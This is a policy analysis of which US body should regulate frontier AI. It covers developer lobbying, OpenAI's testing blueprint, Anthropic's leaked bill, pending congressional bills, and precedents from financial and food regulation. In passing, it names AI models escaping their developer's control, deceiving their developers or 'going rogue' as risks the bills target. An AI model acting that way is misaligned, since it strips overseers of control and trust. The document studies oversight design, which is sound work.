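Unlike a bank, a frontier AI developer cannot switch regulators by changing its charter. But no statute yet puts a particular agency in charge of frontier models, so developers can try to influence which one Congress or the president chooses. Their published proposals, lobbying disclosures, campaign donations, lawsuits and leaked drafts show some of what they want.

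| Company or group | Body it has wanted in charge | Position on preemption | How its position has moved since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CAISSI, with power to test models but not to block them | In favor, once a full federal framework exists | Proposed a federal licensing agency in 2023; now wants mandatory tests without a veto |
| Anthropic | Commerce, which would ask a court to block a dangerous model | Only in return for a strong federal standard | Opposed a general ban on state AI laws in 2025; circulated a bill in 2026 that would override some of them |
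| Google | Existing regulators, with technical advice from NIST | In favor | Little change on who should regulate; asked for preemption in 2025 |
| Microsoft | A new licensing agency (2023 proposal) | Lobbied for the 2025 ban on state laws | From proposing a new regulator to seeking limits on the states |
| Meta | No particular body | Lobbied for the 2025 ban | Opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024; has paid for state election campaigns since 2025 |
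| xAI | Unclear; Elon Musk called for a federal "referee" in 2023 | No clear general position; has sued over two state laws | Musk supported SB 1047 in 2024, before the lawsuits |
| Investors behind Leading the Future | Congress, setting one national standard | Strongly in favor | From opposing individual bills to funding a national campaign |

The preemption entries for Microsoft and Meta are based on a June 2025 Financial Times report that their lobbyists, along with Google's and Amazon's, were urging senators to pass the ten-year ban on state AI laws.

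OpenAI's position on regulation has changed considerably. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke licenses. By March 2025 the company was proposing that developers who worked voluntarily with the federal government get relief from state laws.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ten-year ban in a 2025 essay, arguing that a patchwork of state rules would be better than no rules. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* presented the essay as an established company's attempt to limit competition. Anthropic then endorsed California's SB 53, which it said would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. The law would therefore require little change at Anthropic, but it would stop a rival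 from dropping those practices to save money.

### OpenAI's blueprint for a civilian tester

On June 2, 2026, the day Trump signed the executive order that gave the NSA the leading role, OpenAI published a different plan. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) noted that the company wanted civilian scientists at CAISI, as the unit was then called, to take that role instead.

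OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that Congress make CAISI permanent, with a director who reports to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet official. The security agencies would lend it experts and classified data. Once CAISI had enough staff and skill, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI could recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to release the model, but would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

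OpenAI also proposed what it calls "reverse federalism". Congress would adopt the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws, add CAISI's testing, and then preempt state laws on the same risks.

Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security + Technology, a think tank, wrote a line-by-line commentary on the plan, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Khan (2026) calls the missed-deadline rule "automatic permission". Suppose CAISI has two teams, each evaluation takes one team six weeks, and the deadline is eight weeks. If five developers submit models on the same day, CAISI will finish two evaluations in time, and the other three developers can release their models untested. CAISI would be most likely to miss deadlines when several developers were racing each other.

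Khan's other main concern is that preemption could free developers from state rules before the federal ones work. Congress can preempt state laws in a sentence, but CAISI would need years to develop some of the tests that are supposed to replace them. There is still no agreed way to measure *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, though OpenAI makes it a priority for testing.

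OpenAI had partly anticipated both objections. It proposed giving CAISI new duties gradually, along with the money and staff to perform them, and preempting state law only with a "comprehensive federal framework" in place. It also argued that good evaluation needs many sources of expertise, not a single gatekeeper. But OpenAI cannot control which parts of its plan Congress adopts. Preemption is popular with industry and costs the Treasury nothing, so it could easily pass without the rest.

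OpenAI's plan went further than the executive order, which made early access voluntary and dealt only with cyber capabilities. OpenAI asked for mandatory testing that would also cover biological weapons and loss of control. But the agency it wanted in charge would have no power to stop a release, which suited the company.

### What testers and developers give each other

An office that tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers needs the companies more than an ordinary regulator does. Khan points out that such an office needs access to the model, current testing methods and people who have worked at the frontier, and that the developers have most of each. A developer also decides how much its engineers explain, whether testers see a version without the usual safeguards, and how many days they have to test it.

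In return, the office offers knowledge of foreign hackers or weapons that a company could not get on its own. A company can also cite the office's approval to reassure the public, as Anthropic did after the June shutdown when it quoted CAISI's researchers on the strength of the company's safeguards. A friendly testing office may also argue a developer's case inside the government when another agency is alarmed.

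The companies can also supply political support. OpenAI asked Congress to give CAISI a statutory basis, a larger budget and more freedom in hiring. Khan estimates that a House bill then in draft implied a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times what it had. This resembles the futures exchanges' defense of the CFTC, although OpenAI also asked the government to restrict federal use of models that had not passed a recognized evaluation.

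CAISSI needs access from developers, so it has a reason to be gentle even if no company makes a threat. There are roughly five frontier developers, and if one stopped cooperating, CAISSI would lose about a fifth of what it studies. Its staff might soften a report or agree to a shorter test to avoid that. They may also hope to work for a developer later. Khan expects a revolving door to be "close to unavoidable" because so few people elsewhere have the right experience, and recommends cooling-off periods and conflict-of-interest rules.

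Developers can also shape the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to write the methods for measuring recursive self-improvement in collaboration with developers, using data they supply. Khan considers this a more lasting source of influence than the statute because whoever defines the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous. Banning industry from the work would make the tests worse. Khan suggests publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them and leaving the final wording to the public body.

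The companies' advantage has limits. A testing office can buy access to a model after its release, so refusing testing mainly keeps the office from examining the model while it is unreleased or in internal use. Testing is legally voluntary, but since June 2026 a company that declines it has had to take Commerce's export controls into account.

### Why some companies wanted firmer federal rules

Before June 2026, developers mainly complained that federal oversight might grow. According to a memo by the lobbying firm BGR (2026), a May draft of Trump's order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allowed 30. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called this "a minor win" for the industry but said companies still feared the voluntary system would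 become mandatory.

The approach that followed was harder to plan for than a mandatory system. Commerce's order led Anthropic to take two models offline on June 12. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that the administration would choose the first users of OpenAI's new GPT-5.6, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group that represents some leading developers, told Politico there was a "real need for a formal process".

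Lost sales days alone do not explain why a company would prefer a compulsory review to the risk of a sudden shutdown. Suppose each day of sales is worth $10 million. A 14-day review would cost the company $140 million per model, while a one-in-five chance of an 18-day shutdown would cost an average of only $36 million. The company would prefer the review only if it expected shutdowns to become more common, or if a sudden shutdown did other damage, such as driving away customers who had built products on the model. A company can also prepare for a scheduled review and do other work during it.

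The theory that industries accept federal rules when the alternative gets worse, developed for disputes over state law, therefore applies to unpredictable federal action too. June's events strengthened the case for a statute among companies that had not wanted one, but the two developers most affected had already asked for one, so those events do not explain their initial support. OpenAI published its blueprint ten days before the shutdown. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 10, had already proposed giving the government legal authority to "block or deter" a dangerous model's release, with fines based on worldwide revenue.

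Outside the industry, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) also wanted Congress to act. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he judged the House draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its "sweeping preemption" would make it do more harm than good unless Congress changed it.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would put the Commerce Department in charge but give it little freedom to act. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), Commerce would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve deaths, injuries or damage on the scale that California's SB 53 treats as catastrophic. It would also have to come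 from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

Independent evaluators would check developers' models and report imminent dangers to Commerce within 72 hours. A developer could pay its evaluator, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

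Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, noted that both would preempt state frontier laws, but that Anthropic's draft set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Bullock expected evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. This would be a new form of forum shopping, in which each developer chooses its examiner instead of its regulator.

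The proposed court procedure drew as much criticism. A judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking a model could do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim did consider Anthropic's provisions on security and on models that escape containment better than the FRONTIER Act's.

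*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said the company had written the draft for a few congressional offices and had not included everything it wanted in law. He promised to rewrite the section on preemption to give states a larger role, such as setting standards for evaluators. He defended the use of a court because the power to halt a model is substantial and officials could abuse it, but he agreed that the burden of proof must not be so high that the government could never use that power. He also said it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds taken from California law.

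Cimino compared the procedure to emergency action against dangerous workplaces. Mowshowitz answered that under the workplace law, a judge can order an activity to stop before the employer can respond, and that a government facing a dangerous model needs to be able to act at least that quickly. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had put its business interests first.

Hashim saw the draft as the work of a company protecting itself from a "capricious executive branch". Anthropic's change in position since June supports this reading. In June it wanted the government to have more power to block models than existing law gave, but after the shutdown the company circulated a bill with a demanding court test. But even the June proposal warned against government overreach, and Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon since early in the year.

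Cimino said the bill would not replace the government's national security powers or export controls. If that is right, Commerce could still send a letter like the one that took Anthropic's models offline in June. A company whose main aim was to prevent another shutdown would have tried to remove that power. But the ban on action by other agencies is so broad that a court might have to decide which powers survived.

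On December 7, Amodei said that he had not read the text, that congressional offices had asked for it, and that his team had gone beyond its intended task (EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026)). So the draft is good evidence of what Anthropic's lobbyists thought Congress might accept, but weaker evidence of what Amodei believes.

### Campaign money and lobbying disclosures

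AI companies and investors have also tried to influence who gets elected to Congress and state legislatures. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. It began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, largely from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. In January 2026, it announced that it had raised $125 million in 2025 and had $70 million in hand.

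Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The group hoped to raise $50–75 million. Meta ran a separate effort aimed at state elections, and the New York Times reported that month that its budget was $65 million. These early figures mix promises, donations and budgets, so their total would not be the amount spent on the elections.

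The groups soon took opposing sides in a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan. By late February, Leading the Future had spent about $1.1 million on advertisements against Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state assembly. A group linked to Public First Action was spending $450,000 to support him.

Brockman's donations fit awkwardly with OpenAI's published position. A little over three months after those advertisements, the company was recommending the RAISE Act as part of the foundation for federal law. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, because Brockman gave the money personally and state lawmakers had weakened the act in the meantime, but the company's policy papers alone give an incomplete picture.

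Campaign spending is also better evidence about the fight over preemption than about competition among federal agencies. Both sides' advertisements were about whether government should regulate AI, and they hardly mentioned whether CAISI or the NSA should test models.

Lobbying disclosures come closer to answering that question. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic also reported spending about $3 million in 2025, while Meta, which lobbies on many other subjects, spent about $26 million. Companies must list the issues they lobbied on and the agencies they contacted, but not which side they took or what they asked an agency to do. They also don't have to name an executive who spends less than a fifth of their working time on lobbying. Amazon's chief executive could therefore start the events that led to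 the June shutdown with a phone call that would not appear on any disclosure form.

Lawsuits show more about which officials a company will oppose than about which ones it has as allies. xAI has challenged state officials in California and Colorado, and Microsoft filed a brief supporting Anthropic, a competitor, against the Pentagon in March 2026. Companies sue only after private discussions have failed, so a successful alliance with an agency seldom appears in court records.

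Companies' public praise for an agency, or silence about it, may also reflect fear more than preference. After the June restrictions, industry representatives told Politico that they were wary of pressing the White House for answers, in case it responded with export controls. A policy adviser to leading developers described companies as "walking on eggshells".

### Conviction, predictability or leniency

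A company might support a regulator because it believes its own products are dangerous, because it wants rules it can plan around, or because it expects that regulator to be lenient. A company with any of these motives can say it favors "a strong federal framework", but its reaction to specific bills would depend on which motive it has.

| Bill | Belief in the danger | Desire for predictability | Hope of leniency |
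|---|---|---|---|
| Federal minimum that states can exceed | Support | Doubtful | Oppose |
| One strict national standard, with power to block models | Support | Support | Oppose |
| One weak national standard | Oppose | Support | Support |
| Preemption with no federal standard | Oppose | Doubtful | Support |

A belief that AI is dangerous explains Anthropic's opposition to the 2025 ban on state laws better than a hope of leniency does. Its October draft, as critics read it, belongs in the third row of the table. OpenAI's blueprint falls between the second and third rows, since it would impose real duties but give regulators no power to block. A company hoping for leniency would have lobbied for the 2025 ban, but so would one that sincerely thought regulation would do more harm than AI.

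A company's actions against its own interests are better evidence of why it supports a regulator than its policy papers. If a company keeps supporting an agency after the agency criticizes one of its models, or after Congress gives the agency power to block them, leniency is a poor explanation for the support. Voluntary actions are also informative. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, set out principles for legislation alongside steps the company was already taking. The principles include a legal "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, and Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version on its own models, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Two weeks is a real but small disadvantage in a race, and Anthropic was preparing to go public when it made the announcement.

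Agreement among executives requires little commitment. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favorably to Amodei's first essay on slowing AI development, in September, while questioning whether the industry should police itself at all. By December, Terry (2026) reported a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

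The new Congress may provide a better test. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and Parekh describes the outlook as "a federal floor, not a ceiling". If Congress set only a floor, companies that mainly wanted relief from state laws would have a reason to stop asking for federal rules.

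## Ways of settling jurisdiction and how well they have worked

Congress may soon decide which body oversees frontier AI, and governments have already tried most of the possible ways of assigning jurisdiction in other fields. Auditors and legislators usually examine these arrangements after something has gone wrong, so there is better evidence on how each one fails than on how often it fails.

### Written agreements and joint rules

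The quickest way to settle jurisdiction is a memorandum of understanding, like the one the SEC and the CFTC signed in March 2026, because nobody has to change the law. But an agreement has little effect unless someone checks that the agencies follow it. In 2005 GAO, Congress's audit office, counted 71 agreements among the federal agencies responsible for food safety and found that poor tracking had left most of them ineffective. In one year the FDA and the Agriculture Department both inspected the same 1,451 food plants. A 2002 law allowed the FDA to use the Agriculture Department's inspectors, who were often in these plants every day, but the agencies had not agreed to do so.

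A memorandum can also divide the work without settling who decides in a dispute. When customers began a run on the bank Northern Rock in September 2007, Britain's Treasury, central bank and financial regulator had a written agreement on handling crises. A House of Commons committee later concluded that outsiders saw no clear leader among the three.

In joint rulemaking, agencies write a single rule that binds companies. In 2009 President Barack Obama announced that the Environmental Protection Agency and the Transportation Department would jointly set standards for cars' emissions and fuel economy. They finished in less than a year. California agreed to accept cars that met the federal standards, so carmakers could design one fleet for the whole country.

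However, each agency can hold up a joint rule. The Dodd-Frank Act required six agencies to write a rule by April 2011 on bonuses that encourage bankers to take excessive risks. They proposed one in 2011 and again in 2016, and some of them tried a third time in 2024, without the Federal Reserve or the SEC. The agencies still had not issued a final rule in April 2025, 14 years after the deadline. The car standards involved only two agencies, and carmakers preferred one rule to several, whereas banks were happy to have no bonus rule.

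### Giving one agency the lead

A lead agency can run a review and set its timetable while another body keeps a veto over the project. Since 2005 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has led the federal environmental review of interstate gas pipelines. It approved the Constitution Pipeline, from Pennsylvania to New York, in December 2014. The project also needed a water-quality permit from New York State, which refused one in April 2016. The state may have been right about the harm to its streams. The developers abandoned the pipeline in 2020, though one of them later tried to revive it.

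Removing other agencies' vetoes leaves nobody able to correct a slow or lenient lead agency. Under Europe's GDPR, other national regulators can object to the lead regulator's decision and outvote it. Executive Order 14409 has no similar safeguard. The NSA must consult other offices about covered frontier models, but those offices cannot overrule it.

### Councils and czars

A coordinating council brings agencies together without transferring any of their powers. In 2010 Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which the Treasury secretary chairs. In 2012 the SEC's chair could not win majority support on the commission for stricter rules on money market funds, which many people use like bank accounts. The council published its own proposals that November, and the SEC adopted reforms in 2014. The council's pressure probably helped, although the SEC also had a new chair by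 then. The reforms were not strong enough, since the funds needed federal support again in March 2020.

Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum is an example closer to AI. The competition, data protection and communications regulators set it up in 2020, and the financial regulator joined in 2021. They plan work together, publish joint guidance and have run an advice service for companies whose products fall under more than one regulator. The forum was useful when Google planned to block third-party cookies in its Chrome browser. The competition and data protection regulators examined the plan together because it could have protected users' privacy but also strengthened Google's position in advertising. In 2022 Google made binding commitments on how it would proceed.

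In that case, a regulator had legal power over Google. The forum has no legal powers of its own and cannot settle a dispute between its members. A House of Lords committee warned in 2021 that the forum lacked good ways to resolve conflicts and recommended giving it a basis in statute, but the government did not do so. Four regulators that want to cooperate can manage without a statutory basis, but the forum has not yet faced a dispute in which two members both insisted on deciding.

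A czar who has the president's attention can settle a dispute between agencies faster than a council can. But the czar's influence depends on that attention, and the office can decline with little public notice. The White House drug czar's office, which Congress created in 1988 to coordinate drug policy, published no national strategy for 2017 or 2018, although the law required one every year.

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the AI czar's task force, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Force, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. The task force cannot legally fine a developer that misses the deadline, but few developers would ignore the demand lightly because the administration also controls export licenses and federal contracts. The next president could drop the demand without asking Congress.

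### Britain's experiment with a single regulator

Britain went furthest in merging its financial regulators. From 1997 it combined about ten of them into the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised banks, insurers and markets and protected consumers. A financial group no longer had to deal with several supervisors, and no two agencies could argue over whether a product was a security or a future.

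The merger did not produce closer supervision. Northern Rock relied heavily on short-term borrowing from other financial institutions, and the FSA's own auditors found in 2008 that its supervisors had not properly pursued this weakness. In its 2011 report on the failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland, the FSA concluded that it had focused too much on how firms treated customers and too little on whether banks had enough capital and cash. The two missions had competed for staff and senior officials' time inside one organization, which made it harder for outsiders to see which was being neglected.

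In April 2013 Britain divided the work of the Financial Services Authority (FSA) between a regulator within the Bank of England, which checks that banks and insurers are financially sound, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which protects customers and markets. The split ended the competition between the two missions within one agency, but some products still fell outside the rules. London Capital & Finance, which the FCA had authorized, collapsed in 2019 owing about 11,600 investors £237 million. Its main product, a type of bond, was largely unregulated, and an independent inquiry found that FCA staff had too often treated complaints about it as outside their jurisdiction.

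The merger should not be blamed for the 2008 crisis. The United States had many financial regulators and failed to stop AIG, and the Netherlands, which had already divided its regulators much as Britain later did, still had to rescue its largest banks. The British case is better evidence that merging agencies moves disputes about priorities inside the merged agency than that it makes supervision worse.

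### Federal minimum standards

Under a federal floor, states can set stricter rules, so there is no single decision-maker. The federal minimum wage, for example, has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, while about 30 states require more. If Congress had instead capped state minimums at the federal rate, its inaction would have held down wages in all of those states.

The main weakness is that a federal minimum can become the standard almost everywhere. The Environmental Law Institute found in 2013 that 36 states had laws that could stop their officials from protecting waters more strictly than federal law did.

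An episode before the financial crisis provides unusually good evidence of a ceiling's effects. In January 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency exempted national banks from state laws against predatory lending. Other lenders still had to follow those laws, so the economists Marco Di Maggio and Amir Kermani could compare the two groups. They estimated that the exemption increased annual lending by 11% between 2004 and 2006 and made house prices grow faster. For those three years the ceiling looked like a success to borrowers and banks, and anyone evaluating it in 2006 would probably have agreed. Lending, house prices and employment then fell sharply.

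### Europe's AI Office

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission's AI Office authority over general-purpose AI models. National bodies supervise most systems that companies build with those models. If a Spanish bank uses an American developer's model to decide who gets a loan, the AI Office oversees the model and a Spanish authority oversees the lending system.

A fault can cross that boundary. The bank's system might reject qualified applicants because of how the developer trained the model, which the Spanish authority has no power to inspect. The authority can ask the AI Office for the information it needs, and the Office should respond within 30 days. When one company makes both the model and the system, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the Office can supervise both. In November 2025 the Commission proposed making this power exclusive and extending it to AI built into the largest online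 platforms and search engines.

Developers have had duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the market before August 2025. The AI Office can now demand documents, test a model itself, require changes, and restrict a model's availability in the European market or withdraw it. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

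These enforcement powers are four months old, and such cases are slow. If the Office took as long as Ireland's privacy regulator took to draft its WhatsApp decision, a case it opened on the first day would reach a draft in August 2028. Most of the Office's practical influence so far has come from the voluntary code of practice it published in July 2025 to help developers meet their duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

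The arrangement avoids one fault of the GDPR, because a developer cannot choose its regulator by moving its European headquarters. But the Commission has a conflict that a national privacy regulator does not, because it also negotiates trade with the United States, whose government objects to European rules for American technology companies. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, a consensus is emerging around requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks, despite the change in American politics. If that consensus holds, American and European officials may disagree more about who enforces the requirement than about whether to have it.

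### What the American bills would do

The first major House draft of 2026 was the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, it would have written CAISI into law, with a director chosen by the commerce secretary. Private organizations would have audited developers. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* pointed out that no federal agency could have vetoed a model. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

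The draft improved on state law in one respect. Unlike California and New York law, it would not have required actual harm before an incident counted as critical, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But its definition left out models that deceive their developers. Both differences could matter in a case like the Hugging Face breach.

In July the same sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would give developers protections that Anthropic did not have in June. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the secretary could renew the final order after a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have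 to justify the order, and could then go to court.

The July bill would have replaced the three-year bar with a ban on new state duties in three areas: audits, incident reports and disclosure of catastrophic risks. States would generally have kept authority over how people deploy and use AI, as the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, noted. Trahan's summary says the clause was "aimed at" statutes such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but governors had signed both before the bill existed, so the word "new" left room for a lawsuit over whether the ban covered them.

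The FRONTIER Act's main administrative weakness was its new office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill created an under secretary of commerce for AI security in a single line of its definitions. That official would have had 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, license private evaluators and decide when a changed model counts as a new one.

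By December 4, Congress had three newer proposals. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would put a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Maloy is the only Republican sponsoring any of the three.

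The last column of the table is a judgment about where agencies would be likely to disagree.

| Proposal | Who would check models | Who could block one | State law | Likely boundary dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June) | Private auditors, under CAISI | No federal agency | Three-year bar on covered laws | Which state laws the bar covers |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Private evaluators licensed by Commerce | Commerce secretary, for limited periods | No new duties on audits, incidents or risk disclosure | Whether other federal agencies could still act |
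| Revised FRONTIER Act | Private evaluators, under a Commerce office | Commerce | Stronger laws survive | Which state laws are stronger |
| MONITOR Act | Private evaluators, under a Commerce licensing office | Commerce, by refusing approval | Stronger laws survive | Whether a licensed model also needs FDA review for medical use |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary | Stronger laws survive | Whether Commerce can slow a model that the Pentagon wants |

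The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. The secretary's power to issue emergency orders would start almost immediately, but most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028.

Private evaluators under the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts could have the same incentives as credit-rating agencies, which companies pay to rate the debt they issue. The commission that investigated the 2008 crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006. Moody's federal license did not prevent this. Khan suggests in a commentary on OpenAI's plan that, with only about five frontier developers, government evaluators could be faster and more independent than private ones,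 for which a market barely exists.

Government evaluators who work inside a company can also become too close to it. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has long kept examiners inside the largest banks. In 2009 it asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision, and he found that staff deferred too much to bankers and were reluctant to speak up. Rotating evaluators between developers would help, but they would need time to learn each new company's systems.

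### An industry-run regulator

An industry-run AI regulator could copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join. FINRA writes rules, inspects members and can fine or expel them, while the SEC approves its rules and hears appeals. State securities officials can still pursue fraud. An equivalent for AI could pay engineers more than the government does and update its tests quickly.

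FINRA's predecessor made a costly mistake about its jurisdiction. Between 2003 and 2005, it heard from at least five credible sources that certificates of deposit sold by the financier Allen Stanford might be fraudulent. Staff did not investigate properly, partly because they doubted that certificates from a foreign bank were securities. The fraud, which eventually involved about $7 billion, continued until 2009.

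An AI version would also have far fewer members. One brokerage firm among 3,000 has little influence over FINRA, but each of five frontier developers might supply a fifth of the budget and most of the expertise. Members would be judging their closest competitors, so the body could be too lenient with everyone or too harsh on a newcomer. It also might not be able to block a model by itself. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because private bodies need government supervision when they use such powers. Commerce would probably have to confirm an order, reopening the question of which agency has the final say. State law would still apply unless Congress preempted it, and a company could argue that the industry's approval showed it had acted reasonably.

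### Which committee writes the law

Congressional committees have their own turf, so merging agencies without merging committees can leave oversight divided. Congress combined 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In 2004, the commission that investigated the attacks found that the department's leaders answered to 88 committees and subcommittees.

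AI bills are more concentrated, but still widely spread. According to Lawfare, about 37% of those in the Senate have gone to the Commerce Committee, 16% to the next most active committee, 9% to the third, and the remaining 38% to other committees. Republican Ted Cruz, who favors deregulation, chairs the Commerce Committee until January. Its leading Democrat, Maria Cantwell, released a separate plan in October that would give the federal government a testing role (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

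In the House, the dispute over committees affects where Commerce's testing unit would go. A June text from the House Science Committee (2026) would put a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST, which the committee oversees. The July FRONTIER Act instead relied on a new under secretary and directed annual reports on private evaluators to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. Members would have a reason to fight over this choice even if they agreed on how to test models.

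Faisal (2026), in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, relays a New York Times report that turf fights between committees have slowed AI legislation. Faisal also says that the obstacle is turf rather than policy, but the evidence for that is weaker. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September, so getting through committee was not enough. Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

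Members of Congress still disagree about state law and whether tests should be compulsory. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have let the federal government block unsafe models but also overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In June, some Democrats were seeking a compromise with Republicans, while others wanted sweeping rules (Roll Call, *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress*, 2026).

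The Energy and Commerce chair, Brett Guthrie, is hard to classify. Faisal reports that Guthrie said in September that the FRONTIER Act, the July bill, would not advance. In October Guthrie supported a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*), though the bill would have let the commerce secretary suspend a model. The bill would also have strengthened Guthrie's own committee, so an objection to the rest of it, or pressure from party leaders, explains the decision better than a wish to guard territory.

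Some senators want a new committee. Ruben Gallego has proposed a bipartisan Select Committee on AI with subpoena power. His office says the committee's subjects would include national security, workers, children, privacy, elections and energy, so it would overlap with much of what existing committees do. John Hickenlooper suggested in a November letter that such a committee could "complement" the existing ones (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, 2026).

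A select committee can investigate a subject and draw attention to it, but it may not be able to write a law. When House Speaker Nancy Pelosi created one on climate change in 2007, John Dingell, who chaired Energy and Commerce, objected to losing jurisdiction. The new committee held hearings for four years without power to approve bills, and the House's main climate bill went through Energy and Commerce. A Senate committee on AI would need legislative authority to avoid this, and members of the committees that would lose some of their own authority will have a vote on whether to grant it.

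### The case against a single regulator

Consolidating jurisdiction in one regulator would leave nobody to act if that regulator failed. But a second federal agency adds little protection if the same president chooses the leaders of both and wants neither to act. A state attorney general, who answers to different voters, may add more.

The July FRONTIER Act would have made the commerce secretary's emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would have known whom to deal with. But if the secretary had been wrong about a model, or close to its developer, the NSA could have done little more than warn people.

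Rasser favors a single statutory agency to review AI security, with safeguards against industry influence, proper funding and a way to recognize allied countries' reviews. Rasser answers the objection that companies would capture the agency by arguing that a system that acts on companies' untested claims is already open to capture. This is a good argument for having one body that tests such claims, but that body need not be the only one with the power to act on them. Congress could put a single Commerce office in charge of emergency suspensions, have the NSA test the same models separately, and leave state attorneys general free to sue. Developers would have to satisfy more officials, but a commerce secretary who ignored a dangerous model would have to justify that decision when other officials had not ignored it.
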